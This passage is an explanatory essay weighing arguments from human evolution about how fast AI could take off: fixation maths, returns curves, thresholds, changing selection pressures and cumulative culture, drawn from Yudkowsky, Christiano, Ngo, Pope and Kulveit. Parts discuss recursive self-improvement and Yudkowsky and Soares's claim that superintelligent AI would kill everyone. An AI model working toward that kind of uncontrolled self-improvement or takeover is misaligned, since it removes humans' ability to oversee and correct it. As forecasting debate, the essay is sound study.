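Yudkowsky also makes an argument from population genetics about single mutations. A mutation has a fitness advantage s if its bearers leave, on average, 1 + s times as many offspring as the rest of the population. At first only one individual carries the mutation, so an accident can easily remove it. For small s, the chance that it spreads to the whole population, an outcome called fixation, is about 2s. If it does spread, fixation takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations, where N is the population size and ln is the natural logarithm.

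A mutation with a 3 percent advantage in a population of 500,000 has only a 6 percent chance of reaching fixation. If it does, fixation takes about 875 generations (2 × ln(N)/0.03, where ln(N) is 13.1). The table applies the same formulas to weaker mutations in the same population, assuming 25 years per generation.

| Fitness advantage | Chance of fixation | Generations to fixation | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
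| 3% | 6% | 875 | 22,000 |
| 0.3% | 0.6% | 8,750 | 219,000 |
| 0.03% | 0.06% | 87,500 | 2.2 million |
| 0.003% | 0.006% | 875,000 | 22 million |

A mutation in the bottom row would take longer to spread than hominins have existed. Weaker mutations are also less likely to spread, and they add less fitness when they do. Suppose favourable mutations arise at a fixed rate, but each becomes a tenth as advantageous. A tenth as many will spread, and each of those will add a tenth as much fitness, so fitness will rise at a hundredth of its former speed.

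If improvements to hominin brains had brought less and less fitness, brain evolution should therefore have almost stopped. Yudkowsky applies this argument even to an estimate by Hawks and colleagues that human genes have changed up to a hundred times faster since farming began. Much of that change may concern diet or skin colour, but any mutations in it that improved the brain had a large enough fitness advantage to spread.

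The argument sets a minimum for the fitness return, but the capability return could still be lower. A tiny gain in ability might bring many more offspring if rivals are closely matched and the winner takes most of the reward. Yudkowsky accepts that this can happen in runaway sexual selection, where everyone wants the mate who seems cleverest, even by a small margin. A machine working out how a protein folds gets no such disproportionate benefit from being slightly better.

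The floor also doesn't limit how rare improvements can become. Useful mutations might have become rarer without becoming weaker, so that each took longer to appear but then spread as quickly as before. The only evidence against this is the pace of change in the fossil record, so the argument about mutations can't replace the rougher one about dates.

### Missing rivals and stronger selection

One species dominates living by intelligence, whereas poison has millions of users and none has pulled far enough ahead to take over. If further selection produced smaller and smaller gains in ability, a species that was far ahead would find its lead hard to extend, and others would have time to catch up. Yudkowsky gives language as an example. With diminishing returns, complex grammar should have been much harder to evolve than protolanguage, a simpler kind of speech without it. Chimpanzees should then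 have arrived at protolanguage while hominins were slowly acquiring grammar, but they did not.

*H. sapiens* once had near rivals, including Neanderthals and *H. erectus*, which lived in Java until about 110,000 years ago. Their absence today may mean only that one species displaced the others. The large gap between hominins and all other primates still needs explaining. In a 2011 debate that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Hanson observed that early humans displaced their competitors because species have few ways to share what they have gained, whereas farmers and industrialists could copy one another. This explains why chimpanzees could not borrow hominin brain genes, but not why they did not evolve similar ones. Perhaps selection never favoured those abilities in chimpanzees, in which case the gap is little evidence about whether returns diminish.

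Yudkowsky had not settled on an explanation when he wrote *Surprised by Brains* (2008), in which two imaginary observers argue about hominins before civilisation begins. The sceptic asks why chimpanzees, which share 95 percent of the genome, won't be 95 percent as good at trading ideas. The believer suggests a critical threshold in cognition, compounding gains from learning during childhood, or successive improvements that hominins had begun to make and chimpanzees had not. The believer allows that these may all be true.

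His next post, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), develops the idea of successive improvements by describing cascades, in which each change opens the way to another. Yudkowsky guesses that modelling other animals' behaviour may have led to better self-modelling, then to language, then to politics, in which outwitting rivals was so advantageous that selection for intelligence increased. He uses the phrase "we fell up the stairs" to describe how a steady search can produce what looks like a jump if it happens to find one rich source of improvements after another.

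That post says that selection did not speed up, but by 2013 Yudkowsky thought that selection on brains almost certainly had. Scorpions may compete on armour, but the more hominins used their brains, the more their success depended on having better brains than their rivals. The apparent acceleration of brain growth might then come entirely from stronger selection, even if returns were strictly linear. This concession is important because it removes the fossil evidence for increasing returns.

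Yudkowsky gives two reasons to doubt that selection increased enough to mask falling returns. The first is that the total amount of selection cannot rise without limit. If two parents have sixteen children and two survive to breed, selection has cut the number in half three times. Selection can shift towards brains, but then fewer of those deaths can depend on disease resistance.

The second is that complex machinery has to evolve in sequence. If gene B helps only those who already carry gene A, selection cannot favour B much until A is common. If each change brought a 3 percent advantage and had to spread through a population of 500,000 before the next could start, the roughly 300,000 generations since the split from chimpanzees would allow about 340 successive changes. Many such sequences can run in parallel, and stronger selection shortens each step, but each change still has to follow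 the ones it depends on. Yudkowsky thinks this is why human brains still look like enlarged chimpanzee brains, even if selection on them was intense for millions of years.

He argues that anyone who believes in a great surge of selection should also believe that humans are vastly more intelligent than chimpanzees. If heavy selection had produced only a small cognitive gap, each mutation would have added very little, and such mutations seldom spread. The claim that they seldom spread again assumes that fitness and cognitive ability are correlated.

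### Folding the curve in

In his final step, which he calls folding in, Yudkowsky takes the curve that relates effort to ability and lets the ability supply the effort. Hominins could not use their intelligence to improve their own brains in this way.

Yudkowsky compares AI self-improvement to reinvesting the interest on a bond. Someone who spends the interest might collect a total of $10 after one year, $20 after two and $30 after three, while someone who uses it to buy more bonds gets compound growth. In his collected debate with Hanson, he writes this change as a switch from y = f(t), where progress depends on time, to dy/dt = f(y), where the speed of progress depends on the level already reached. He adds that nobody could really describe a self-improving AI by solving such an equation.

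A slightly more careful version shows how much the conclusion depends on returns. It is an illustration, with no measured quantities in it. Let ability be

A = E^q

where E is all the effort spent so far and q measures returns. Returns are linear if q is 1, diminishing if it is lower and increasing if it is higher. Each extra unit of effort adds q × E^(q − 1) to ability. Under natural selection, effort arrives at a steady rate. Once the curve is folded in, it arrives at a rate equal to A, so

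rate of improvement = q × E^(q − 1) × A

Since E is A^(1/q), this becomes

rate of improvement = q × A^(2 − 1/q)

The growth exponent is therefore 2 − 1/q. Under steady effort it would be 1 − 1/q, so folding ability back into effort adds 1. In the table, ability and cumulative effort both start at 1, and a unit of time is the time cumulative effort would take to double at its starting pace.

| q | Growth exponent when folded in | Ability after 3 units, steady effort | Ability after 3 units, folded in | Ability after 10 units, folded in |
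|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 3.0 | 6.6 | 81 |
| 1 | 1 | 4.0 | 20 | 22,026 |
| 1.25 | 1.2 | 5.7 | 1,024 | infinite after 4 units |

Linear returns turn steady progress into exponential growth. The percentage growth rate rises only if the growth exponent, q, is above 1. Yudkowsky reads the fossil record as showing linear or moderately better-than-linear progress over time, but concedes that stronger selection may explain the excess. If it does, the natural estimate of q is about 1, which is enough for a very large takeoff.

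The evolutionary evidence is stronger against the logarithmic returns of the fizzle scenario, where reinvestment barely helps. If ability rose by one point each time cumulative effort doubled, going from 10 points to 20 would take about a thousand times the effort already spent. Hominin evolution would have slowed drastically with such returns, and Yudkowsky is right that there is no sign of this.

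Speed in years depends on the length of the unit, which is the time a field would need to double its cumulative effort at its latest pace. A field that has worked at a constant pace for 60 years would need another 60. A field whose effort has doubled every two years would need only about three. With linear returns, a twentyfold gain in ability takes 180 years in the first case and less than nine in the second. Building and testing each new system would add delays that the smooth equation leaves out.

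We cannot estimate q from the fossil record alone, because the estimate depends on what we assume about effort. Suppose selection on brains was three times as strong in the second of two equal periods, and each period added the same amount of ability. Cumulative effort rose from 1 to 4 while ability rose from 1 to 2, so q is 0.5 and the folded-in growth exponent is 0, which means ability would rise by the same amount each year forever. Suppose instead that selection was steady and that we count effort from the first neurons, 500 million years ago. Hominin brains then tripled during roughly the last 1 percent of the effort. If brain volume stood for ability, q would be about 110 and the growth exponent almost 2. But chimpanzee brains had just as much time and did not triple, so elapsed time cannot be a good measure of effort.

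The fold also assumes that a mind twice as able does twice as much to improve its successor. Human evolution did not include that feedback loop, so its history can't test the assumption. Hanson replied in 2008 that earlier kinds of growth had also made new kinds possible, and that the dispute was about how closely self-improving AI resembles those cases. Yudkowsky answered that a description too coarse to include the new feedback loop could not support a forecast that ignored it. He has a good case that past trends needn't continue, but he needs a further argument to show that the new trend will be explosive.

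### Bottleneck or breakthrough

Yudkowsky expects the fold to produce one of two results. A self-improving mind that starts too weak to make improvements that matter soon gets stuck, while one strong enough to make them improves faster and faster. He calls this "bottleneck or breakthrough", and in 2008 he gave two examples of bottlenecks. A compiler, which translates a program into machine instructions, can be run on its own code, but after becoming perhaps 50 percent faster it never improves again. EURISKO, an AI program by Doug Lenat that could modify its own rules of thumb, found some that worked better and used them to find a few more, but then stopped finding any.

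He thought AI could progress steadily, at a pace people could follow, only if a law of diminishing returns had exactly the right strength. He called this the soft-takeoff keyhole, and he thought that steady brain evolution and accelerating human technology together almost ruled it out. His post *Hard Takeoff* (2008) places the breakthrough at the point where an AI can do AI theory as well as human researchers, which would mean being able to rewrite the standard textbook on AI and not just its own code.

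In the simple equation, ability neither stalls nor explodes at any q between 0.5 and 0.8, so a soft takeoff does not require q to fall in a narrow range. At 0.5, ability grows in a straight line, and at 0.8 it grows roughly as the fourth power of time. Even at a q of 1, growth can be slow or fast, depending on the unit of time. A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* made this point, noting that the growth rate in Yudkowsky's bond equation could take any value. Another asked how Yudkowsky could call a soft takeoff unlikely while also saying that no mathematics could predict the path.

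Yudkowsky replied that these are different problems, like predicting an asteroid's exact path and estimating the size of the small region it must cross to hit the Earth. He argued that people would call only a tiny part of the enormous range of possible speeds of improvement "gradual", so an AI will probably seem either stuck or explosive. The second commenter objected that AI does not start at a random point in that range, because people do all the early work on it and it later still depends for a time on an economy that runs at human speed. This seems the better argument about the beginning of a takeoff, when AI and human researchers work together. It is weaker once AI does nearly all the work and no longer needs people to make the parts.

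### From a steady curve to a threshold

Yudkowsky's more recent argument from human evolution relies less on the shape of a returns curve. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online material for his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the comparison with chimpanzees as evidence of a threshold. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts, and no special module for engineering explains why only one species reached the Moon. Hominin brains grew and improved slightly at each step, yet a vast gap between the two species' abilities opened quickly by evolutionary standards.

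A threshold in this sense is compatible with smooth underlying change, just as a little more uranium can turn a dying reaction in a nuclear pile into a growing one. But it is a different claim from linear returns. The 2013 argument is that brains improved steadily, so each step stayed about as easy as the last, whereas the later argument is that a sudden gap in achievements shows some steps were worth far more than others. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky had said that the comparison with chimpanzees only "lightly suggests" a threshold, because several million years are enough for many separate adaptations to add up, a difficulty the newer text does not resolve.

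Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know what the human threshold was. They mention communication, abstract concepts, and a mixture of abilities that all had to become good enough together. They allow that language and science may not act as thresholds for AI, since AI systems have had some knowledge of both from the start. AI might instead cross a threshold when it gains long-term memory or continuous learning, or when it can build better AI.

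A larger network is also not certain to bring a jump. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and an unofficial estimate gives GPT-4 about 1.8 trillion. That thousandfold increase over four years equals five or six successive increases of the size that separates chimpanzee brains from human brains. Progress over the same years looked gradual on some measures and abrupt on others.

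The main claim of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, requires only that AI keep improving, at any speed, until it surpasses people. They use the possibility of a threshold to argue for acting early, because a developer who doesn't know where the threshold is may get little warning before crossing it.

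## The case that evolution changed what it was selecting for

A wide gap between the achievements of two species could arise because natural selection began to favour abilities that had brought little advantage before, without brain design crossing any threshold. Christiano made this argument in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), and it became an influential reply to people who expect AI to repeat the human leap. Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020) quotes it at length, names it the changing selection pressures argument, and questions whether it works.

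### A change of target

A chimpanzee's reproductive success depends very little on making technology, doing science or passing on knowledge. Selection therefore did little to improve the abilities these require, and Christiano thinks fairly simple changes might have made chimpanzees much better at all three. At some point in the hominin line, these abilities began to increase reproductive success, so selection favored them and they improved quickly by evolutionary standards, though still in small steps.

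Selection could miss something so valuable partly because it doesn't favour traits for their future benefits. It also acts mainly on individuals, while much of the benefit of human intelligence goes to groups. Someone who teaches the neighbours a better way to hunt may have no more children as a result, even if the whole group prospers.

Developers, by contrast, want useful AI at every stage. If some general ability makes a system far more useful, they will try to build it into weak systems too, even at higher cost or lower speed. Christiano therefore expects usefulness to rise without a comparable jump. He allows that the target can shift within a single training run, but not for the field as a whole. His post *Arguments about fast takeoff* argues more generally for a gradual takeoff, on the grounds that a worse version of a technology is easier to build and a somewhat worse general AI would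 have almost as much impact. He names nuclear weapons as the biggest historical exception.

A change in what evolution selects for can look like increasing returns, as an invented example shows. Suppose selection produces ten points of improvement every 100,000 years, spread over all of an animal's traits, and each point takes the same amount of selection. For six million years, 1 percent of the selection falls on cultural skill, which gains 6 points. Then the share rises to half, and cultural skill gains 50 points in the next million years. Progress is fifty times as fast, though the skill is no easier to improve. Measuring effort by elapsed time would give a returns exponent q of about 14, when the true value is 1.

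A change in the target of selection can hide diminishing returns, just as stronger selection can. If each point had needed ten times as much selection just as the share rose, cultural skill would still have improved five times as fast as before. Christiano's argument therefore weakens the case for a threshold, but it also weakens Yudkowsky's inference from steady hominin progress to roughly constant returns. Yudkowsky's point that total selection cannot rise without limit helps less here, because the total can stay the same while its target changes.

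Christiano also argues that there is a limit to how much anyone should learn from the human leap. Suppose you give his story a 50 percent chance before looking at the hominin record, and the story makes a leap practically certain. A leap was then at least 50 percent likely overall, so seeing one can at most double the probability of any rival explanation. If you start by giving his story a 5 percent chance, a rival's probability could rise as much as twentyfold, so the limit rules out very little. Yudkowsky answered that theories designed to excuse a few awkward data points often deserve a low starting probability. This argument's strength depends on how plausible the story was in advance, and there is no agreed way to settle that.

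### How rare jumps are

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, reached a similar view of the hominin evidence. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly human breadth) measures a jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. Chess programs, for example, jumped by a little over five years' worth of progress in 2007. Jumps of more than about ten years seem to be rare on measures that people care about, and the group had verified only around five such jumps. The group excludes cases where a measure first rises above zero, since every new product would then count as an infinite jump.

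AI Impacts calls the argument from the human leap "hominid variation" and gives two replies. The first is that evolution was selecting for short-term physical and social success, not for the activities at which humans excel, and humans may not be disproportionately better than earlier hominins at achieving that success. The second is that the human advantage may belong to groups that share innovations through language, not to individual minds.

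If the first reply is right, selection for human-like success could have produced an animal with a chimpanzee-sized brain and recognisably human, though somewhat weaker, abilities. No such animal exists, so this prediction is untested.

A related argument is that the gap came from brain size, so extra hardware might bring AI disproportionate gains. The group replies that if hardware were such a cheap way to improve AI, developers would already be using enormous amounts of it. A jump could happen only if the opportunity appeared suddenly, perhaps because somebody found an algorithm that made much better use of the same computers.

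AI Impacts considers both arguments weak but lists findings that could change its mind. One would be a measure of cognitive ability on which individual humans are radically better than apes, and for which evolution was plausibly selecting, perhaps indirectly. Another would be evidence that individual ability explains human success better than the sharing of innovations does. Finding a fair measure is difficult. *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds*, a reply from 2019, distinguishes what someone can do at the peak of their development from their capacity to learn. A prehistoric hunter and a modern engineer may have a similar capacity to learn but differ enormously in what they can do at their peak. Comparing an engineer with a wild chimpanzee therefore mixes a difference between species with the effects of a long education.

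The low base rate is evidence against a sudden jump in AI capability, but much less so against an intelligence explosion, which can be continuous. AI Impacts was also sceptical of an explosion, because positive feedback loops are common and seldom dominate the world. It said that quantitative models predicting very fast growth would strengthen the case for one. Economists have since built quantitative models of explosive growth, but the results depend on returns that remain uncertain.

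### Would culture have helped a chimpanzee?

Ngo tests Christiano's argument by asking why other animals have so little culture. Chimpanzees have good memories and good social skills, but they lack language and teaching, and they imitate poorly compared with humans. Ngo considers three explanations and gives rough odds for each being the most important:

- Advanced cultural skills are not much use to an animal until its other abilities are close to human level (40 percent).
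- They would be useful, but selection did not directly favour them (45 percent).
- They are too complex for such an animal to acquire (15 percent).

Only the second fits Christiano's argument well. Under the first, usefulness rises steeply once other skills are in place, and a developer who selected for usefulness from the start would meet the same rise. Ngo illustrates this with copying errors. If each learner has a 90 percent chance of copying a skill correctly, the first failure comes on average at the tenth attempt. At 95 percent it comes at the twentieth, so a small gain in accuracy doubles how long the skill lasts. Under the third, prerequisites make later abilities much easier to add, which could also speed up AI suddenly.

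One argument for the second explanation is that a speaker gains nothing from language without a listener, and listeners may be deceived or fail to return a favour. Ngo doubts that these obstacles are enough. Chimpanzees and other animals do evolve to help others to their own disadvantage, often beginning with relatives, and language could have begun in the same way. If proto-culture, a simple early form of culture, would have been even more valuable than such help, its absence is hard to explain. However, Ngo finds it quite plausible that a few thousand years of strong artificial selection could give chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

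In the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected to describing any of this as an evolutionary oversight. Shah compared it to a physics student who takes up abstract algebra late and learns it quickly after years of practising mathematics. The student's ability in algebra rises suddenly only because the student had been trying to learn something else. Shah argued that selection would have favoured a monkey's slight gift for culture only if the gift led the monkey to have more children, however much it might eventually have helped to build a civilisation.

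Another commenter pointed out that the time one skill survives could jump without a jump in the number of skills a group can keep, because some skills, like catching a fish, are easier to teach than others, like building a house. Ngo agreed but thought accuracy would matter more when some skills are prerequisites for others.

Ngo then proposed a cleaner thought experiment, in which someone breeds monkeys for thousands of generations, always choosing those that seem to be making the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah thought the monkeys would get there much more smoothly than humans did, at least if the breeder could reward early signs of intelligence and culture. Ngo leaned slightly towards thinking they would not. This is their main disagreement, because smooth progress would mean that the human leap came mainly from what selection was favouring. Otherwise, the leap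 came from the structure of the problem, and AI developers should expect one too.

### What developers might overlook

Even if evolution missed something simple for a long time, AI developers might too. Ngo points to neural networks, which much of the field dismissed after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969. He also doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted that it would make chimpanzees much fitter. Ngo gave only a 30 percent chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to AI.

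Overlooked ideas rarely cause large jumps in other technologies, but AI depends more on computing power. Suppose a new method makes every unit of computing twice as productive. Researchers who discover it when they have 10 units gain the equivalent of 10 more, but if they discover it when they have 1,000, they gain 1,000. A late insight can therefore bring a larger jump than an early one. But computing power can also substitute for insight, and then its steady growth makes progress smoother. Ngo guessed, without much confidence, that AI had moved from computing power substituting for insights towards computing power multiplying their effect.

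Developers may also aim at the wrong thing. They choose the tasks a network trains on, but training determines its internal workings, which nobody understands well. If developers train on whatever is easy to score and hope that broader ability follows, as happened with GPT-3, that ability is a by-product, as it was in evolution. Shah's reply partly answers this worry, because developers who search poorly can still see gradual progress if they keep judging their systems by how useful they are. A company that trains on tasks that are easy to score still finds out whether customers want the result.

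A more fundamental objection is that the leap shows something about the space of possible minds, whatever selection was favouring. Evolution can move through that space only in small steps, so if intelligence rose quickly, some small changes must add a lot of intelligence. A process that selects directly for intelligence seems more likely to find those changes than one that selects for something else. Christiano's defenders can answer that evolution began to favour intelligence late and then made fast but steady progress, without a sudden jump. Both are possible, and no one can tell from the fossils which is right without a measure of how strongly selection favoured intelligence at each stage. But a change in what evolution selected for cannot by itself prove that small changes add only a little intelligence.

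Ngo concluded that Christiano's argument is plausible but far from fully convincing. He noted that both Christiano and Yudkowsky expect a takeoff that most forecasters would consider fast.

### Elephants, birds and chimpanzees

Christiano and Yudkowsky debated the question in 2021. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, another post on Astral Codex Ten, calls their debate complicated, protracted and indirect. Yudkowsky granted that AI's path should differ at least somewhat from evolution's if developers aim directly for generality. But he thought chimpanzees were useless at engineering because their intelligence isn't general, not just because they weren't selected for engineering. Humans weren't selected for nuclear engineering either, but selection for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals gave them brains that could also build reactors. He concluded that a fairly small genetic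 change must be able to open up a huge range of new abilities.

This is good evidence that such changes exist, but it doesn't establish that AI developers will find one before they build less general systems with large effects. Yudkowsky himself observed that AI systems trained with current methods learn shallow patterns from huge datasets. This gives AI a route to some abilities that was unavailable to evolution.

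When Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, asked how much of the difference between chimpanzees and humans came from brain size, Christiano thought most of it did. Chimpanzees are already exceptionally clever, and brains had been growing faster and faster in both primates and birds, so whatever made large brains worthwhile seemed to predate the human line. He attributed the later change of pace mostly to a new niche.

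Yudkowsky replied that if extra brain tissue were enough for human-level intelligence, larger animals should have developed it first. An elephant's brain weighs three to four times as much as a human's, and a large dinosaur would have spent a smaller share of its energy on each addition. He took this as further evidence that hominins had better algorithms. Christiano answered that elephants use much of their brains to run large bodies. He also pointed to birds, which are clever with very small brains. Their example shows that intelligence can require little brain tissue and still not evolve in most animals, so dinosaurs may have failed to become clever only because cleverness did not benefit them enough.

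Cotra then noted that Yudkowsky had argued for better algorithms between dinosaurs and humans, but not between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky replied that his model did not require a major innovation in that last stretch. This narrows the dispute, because if the last few million years added mostly size and small adjustments, the human leap is not evidence that AI needs a late breakthrough before it takes off. Yudkowsky can still hold that a small improvement at the right point has enormous effects, as in a nuclear pile.

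Christiano expected progress to accelerate. He thought AI output would double about once a year until AI overtook human researchers, then in six months, then in three. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-third chance. He rejected the scenario in which an AI could improve itself explosively within hours but no AI years earlier could do the same thing more slowly.

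### What AI progress has shown

Go was their main test case. Programs had improved by about 200 Elo points a year for decades. Then DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built AlphaGo and a stronger successor that Christiano put about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That was sixteen years of progress in about five, which put it about eleven years ahead of the trend. After allowing for extra hardware and inflated ratings, he estimated the lead at about ten years. That is at the edge of what AI Impacts considers a rare, large jump.

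Christiano attributed it to investment, since a well-funded laboratory had entered a field of small teams and lone programmers. This fits his claim that progress is smooth where many people are already trying hard. But he gave this explanation afterward, and it protects the claim only if someone can say in advance which fields have enough investment. Yudkowsky's view has a similar weakness. Christiano complained that it allowed both smooth trends and sudden breaks before the final explosion.

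Broader measures have since shown fast progress without a single dominating jump. In March 2025 METR estimated that the length of software tasks AI could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is slightly more than a threefold rise each year. At the end of 2025 Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one capability index, found that the best models' scores had risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. This acceleration could come from better methods, more spending or AI's own contribution to research, so we can't tell from it which kind of return is rising.

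The development of coding assistants is closer to what Christiano's argument predicts. In 2021 he expected them to start out almost useless and improve steadily, while Yudkowsky would not have been surprised by five years of stagnation or a leap within two. They became useful gradually, and programmers paid for them long before they could do a whole programmer's job. Nothing comparable happened with chimpanzees. This contrast is evidence that selecting for usefulness produces useful systems early, but it is weaker evidence about what happens once AI can do research without people.

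### From smooth scores to sudden effects

A smooth benchmark trend shows that the measured ability did not jump within the range and period covered. Real-world effects can still arrive suddenly, because many tasks need a minimum level of reliability. Suppose a job has 100 steps, any mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent. The table shows what happens if the error rate halves every year.

| Year | Errors per step | Chance of finishing the job |
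|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 0.02% |
| 1 | 4% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 2% | 13% |
| 3 | 1% | 37% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 61% |
| 5 | 0.25% | 78% |

An employer who needs the job done right more than half the time can't use the system in year 3 but can in year 4, even though the error rate fell by the same proportion every year. People can soften such thresholds by checking the work and doing the steps at which AI fails. Ngo gives this as a reason to expect AI's economic value to grow fairly continuously even if researchers overlook big ideas. An animal has no colleague to make up for its missing skills, so thresholds may have mattered more in evolution than they will for AI in the workplace. But people can't soften the threshold for a task that AI must do without their help.

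Economic output can hide smooth progress in another way. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part that isn't, and notes that the AI part may be too small to matter until shortly before it takes over. Suppose the AI part grows fivefold every year while the rest grows by 3 percent. When the first one-year doubling of total output begins, AI accounts for only about a quarter of the economy, and output has risen by about half over the previous four years. This would count as a fast takeoff under Christiano's test, even though the AI part grew at the same rate throughout.

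## The case that culture made the difference

Hunter-gatherers of the late Pleistocene had larger brains than we do, but no farms, cities or writing. These all appeared in the last 12,000 years or so, about 480 generations, and the moon landing came at the very end. Larger brains can't explain this, and genes probably had too little time to reorganise the brain much. A likelier explanation is that people could keep what earlier generations had discovered and add to it. In that case, the moon landing reflects what hundreds of generations built up together and is poor evidence of what a better individual brain can do.

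### Knowledge that outlives its discoverers

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, probably the best-known defender of this view, argues that people can live in deserts, rainforests and the Arctic because they inherit techniques that nobody could work out alone in a lifetime. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died of malnutrition in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers ate nardoo, a local fern, but apparently skipped the steps that make it safe. Their companion John King went to live with the Yandruwandha and survived. Burke and Wills had the same kind of brain as the Yandruwandha, but it did not make up for the knowledge they lacked.

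Tests on young children also suggest that our special strength is learning from others. Two-year-olds do about as well as chimpanzees at remembering where things are or comparing quantities, but much better at copying a solution somebody shows them.

Individual ability still matters. Chimpanzees raised in human homes never learned to speak more than a few words, so living among people with a rich culture is not enough. Henrich describes a feedback loop in which accumulated know-how made larger brains and better learning more useful, and these in turn allowed more know-how. Muthukrishna, Doebeli, Henrich and colleagues have built formal models of how brains and culture might evolve together.

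How much knowledge a group accumulates depends on how much each generation loses. Suppose each generation learns a fixed share of everything its parents knew and discovers 100 useful techniques of its own. The table shows how many techniques the group knows in the long run.

| Share passed on | Techniques known in the long run |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| 50% | 200 |
| 90% | 1,000 |
| 95% | 2,000 |
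| 99% | 10,000 |
| 100% | No limit; 100 more each generation |

The group that passes on 99 percent ends up with a hundred times as many techniques as the group that passes on nothing, although its members discover no more in a lifetime. Anyone who judged the two groups' brains by their tools would greatly overestimate the difference. A small improvement in learning matters far more near the bottom of the table than near the top. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* cites work by Lewis and Laland suggesting that culture becomes exponentially more useful as copying becomes more accurate.

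### The learning that dies with each animal

Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2023 that this history makes the human leap a bad guide to AI. In most species, on his account, animals go through billions of steps of learning during their lives, but what they learn is lost when they die. The next generation inherits only genes, slightly changed by selection, and has to start learning again.

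Culture removed this bottleneck. Pope supposes that a brain updates itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times over a 20-year generation, while natural selection completes one round. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn is added to culture, culture still gains the equivalent of about 120,000 updates per generation, so Pope concludes that it advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as genes. Brains could have improved smoothly for millions of years with little visible effect until people began to pass on what they learned.

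The figure is very rough because it treats one update in a brain as worth the same as one round of selection. Pope thinks the brain's update is probably worth more, but a round of selection tests every animal in the population, while much of what a person learns is trivial or already known to the people around them. Even if the figure is a thousand times too high, culture is still a hundred times as fast as genes.

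A more serious difficulty is that old knowledge also has to survive. If people passed on only one part in 10,000 of everything they knew, the group in the table would never get beyond about 100 techniques. So Pope's fraction has to apply only to new learning. People must pass on old knowledge almost intact, and that may have been the hard part.

Pope then argues that AI developers have no comparable bottleneck to remove. To reproduce the human case, they would have to run a slow search over designs, let each design learn for about a billion steps, and delete what it had learned before the next step of the search. In practice they put most of their computing into training one large model. For GPT-4, OpenAI predicted some aspects of performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing, which reduced the need for trial runs at full size. Researchers have tried two-level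 methods, in which an outer process learns how an inner process should learn. One such method spent 10 to 40 times as much computing on the inner process as on the outer one, and later work got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner process.

Developers also usually train each new flagship model from scratch, but Pope argues that this wastes relatively little because each model uses far more computing than the one before. If each uses ten times as much, training all the earlier models took only about 11 percent as much computing as training the latest. This part of the argument depends on computing continuing to grow. If ten successive models used equal amounts, starting afresh each time would discard nine-tenths of the total.

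Pope concludes that if we understand what caused the human leap, and that cause is absent from AI development, then evolution should play no part in forecasts of AI, even as an illustration. He doesn't rule out a fast takeoff, which he says might happen if AI speeds up AI research or seeks out training data that gives it new abilities. He expects both to bring a smaller jump than culture did, because neither would suddenly release a learning process many thousands of times faster than anything before it. His explanation also doesn't need Christiano's premise that the target of selection changed, since removing the bottleneck would have produced a leap anyway.

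### Was there really a bottleneck?

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, thinks Pope's history is somewhere between speculative and wrong. Many animals pass on what they learn. Young birds and mammals copy their parents, and animals also affect their offspring through hormones, microbes and structures such as beaver dams. In two regions of the monkey brain, about 10 percent of neurons fire both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it. Kulveit takes these mirror neurons as a sign that monkeys can learn a great deal by imitation. If any species that could pass on learning stood to gain enormously, it is strange that animals so able to imitate did not.

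The table suggests a partial answer. A troop of monkeys that passed on half of what it knew would have a real culture, but would never know more than twice what one generation could discover. Several readers of the exchange made the related point that what matters is whether each generation passes on more than the last, and that without language the other channels can't carry much general knowledge. This rescues a version of Pope's argument, but changes what it needs to explain. Other species passed on some knowledge, where Pope described them as passing on none, so we would need to know why humans lost so much less of it.

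Kulveit mainly argues that nobody knows what made the difference. It may have been language, fire, which let people use less energy on digestion, or the ability to cooperate easily in large groups. Comparing people with chimpanzees today can't settle the question, because human genes have had about ten thousand generations to adapt to life with culture. Chihuahuas are more loyal and harmless than wolves, but that doesn't show that their ancestors had a store of unused loyalty. Similarly, children's talent for learning from adults may be a result of culture rather than its cause.

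Birch and Heyes also treat the origin of cumulative culture as an open question. They propose that cultural evolution itself evolved culturally, meaning that people acquired their ability to learn from others partly through teaching and example. If they are right, learning might keep improving, because each generation could teach the next a better way to learn from others.

Kulveit instead describes culture as a second evolutionary search. Ideas vary, and some spread better than others. An idea becomes common if each person who holds it passes it to more than one other person on average, just as the chain reaction in a nuclear pile grows when k is above 1. This search runs in many brains at once, continues when any one of them dies, and works much faster than genetic evolution. It found fire, trade and symbols. Pope thinks people leapt ahead because more of what they learned reached their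 children, whereas Kulveit attributes the leap to the start of this new search, which may have come long after the capacity to pass on learning appeared.

The difference affects how abrupt a change can be. Kulveit imagines a world in which anyone who repeats one exact string of 128 bits can cast a useful spell. Animals there might be quite able to copy one another, yet gain nothing from it for millions of years until one of them stumbled on the string. If human culture began with something like that, such as a particular feature of language, its rise was a sudden jump from a small cause.

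Pope's conclusion therefore fails at its first condition. But Kulveit's objection doesn't show that AI will make a similar leap, and he doesn't claim that it does. We can't tell whether AI has already passed the corresponding point unless we know what caused the human leap.

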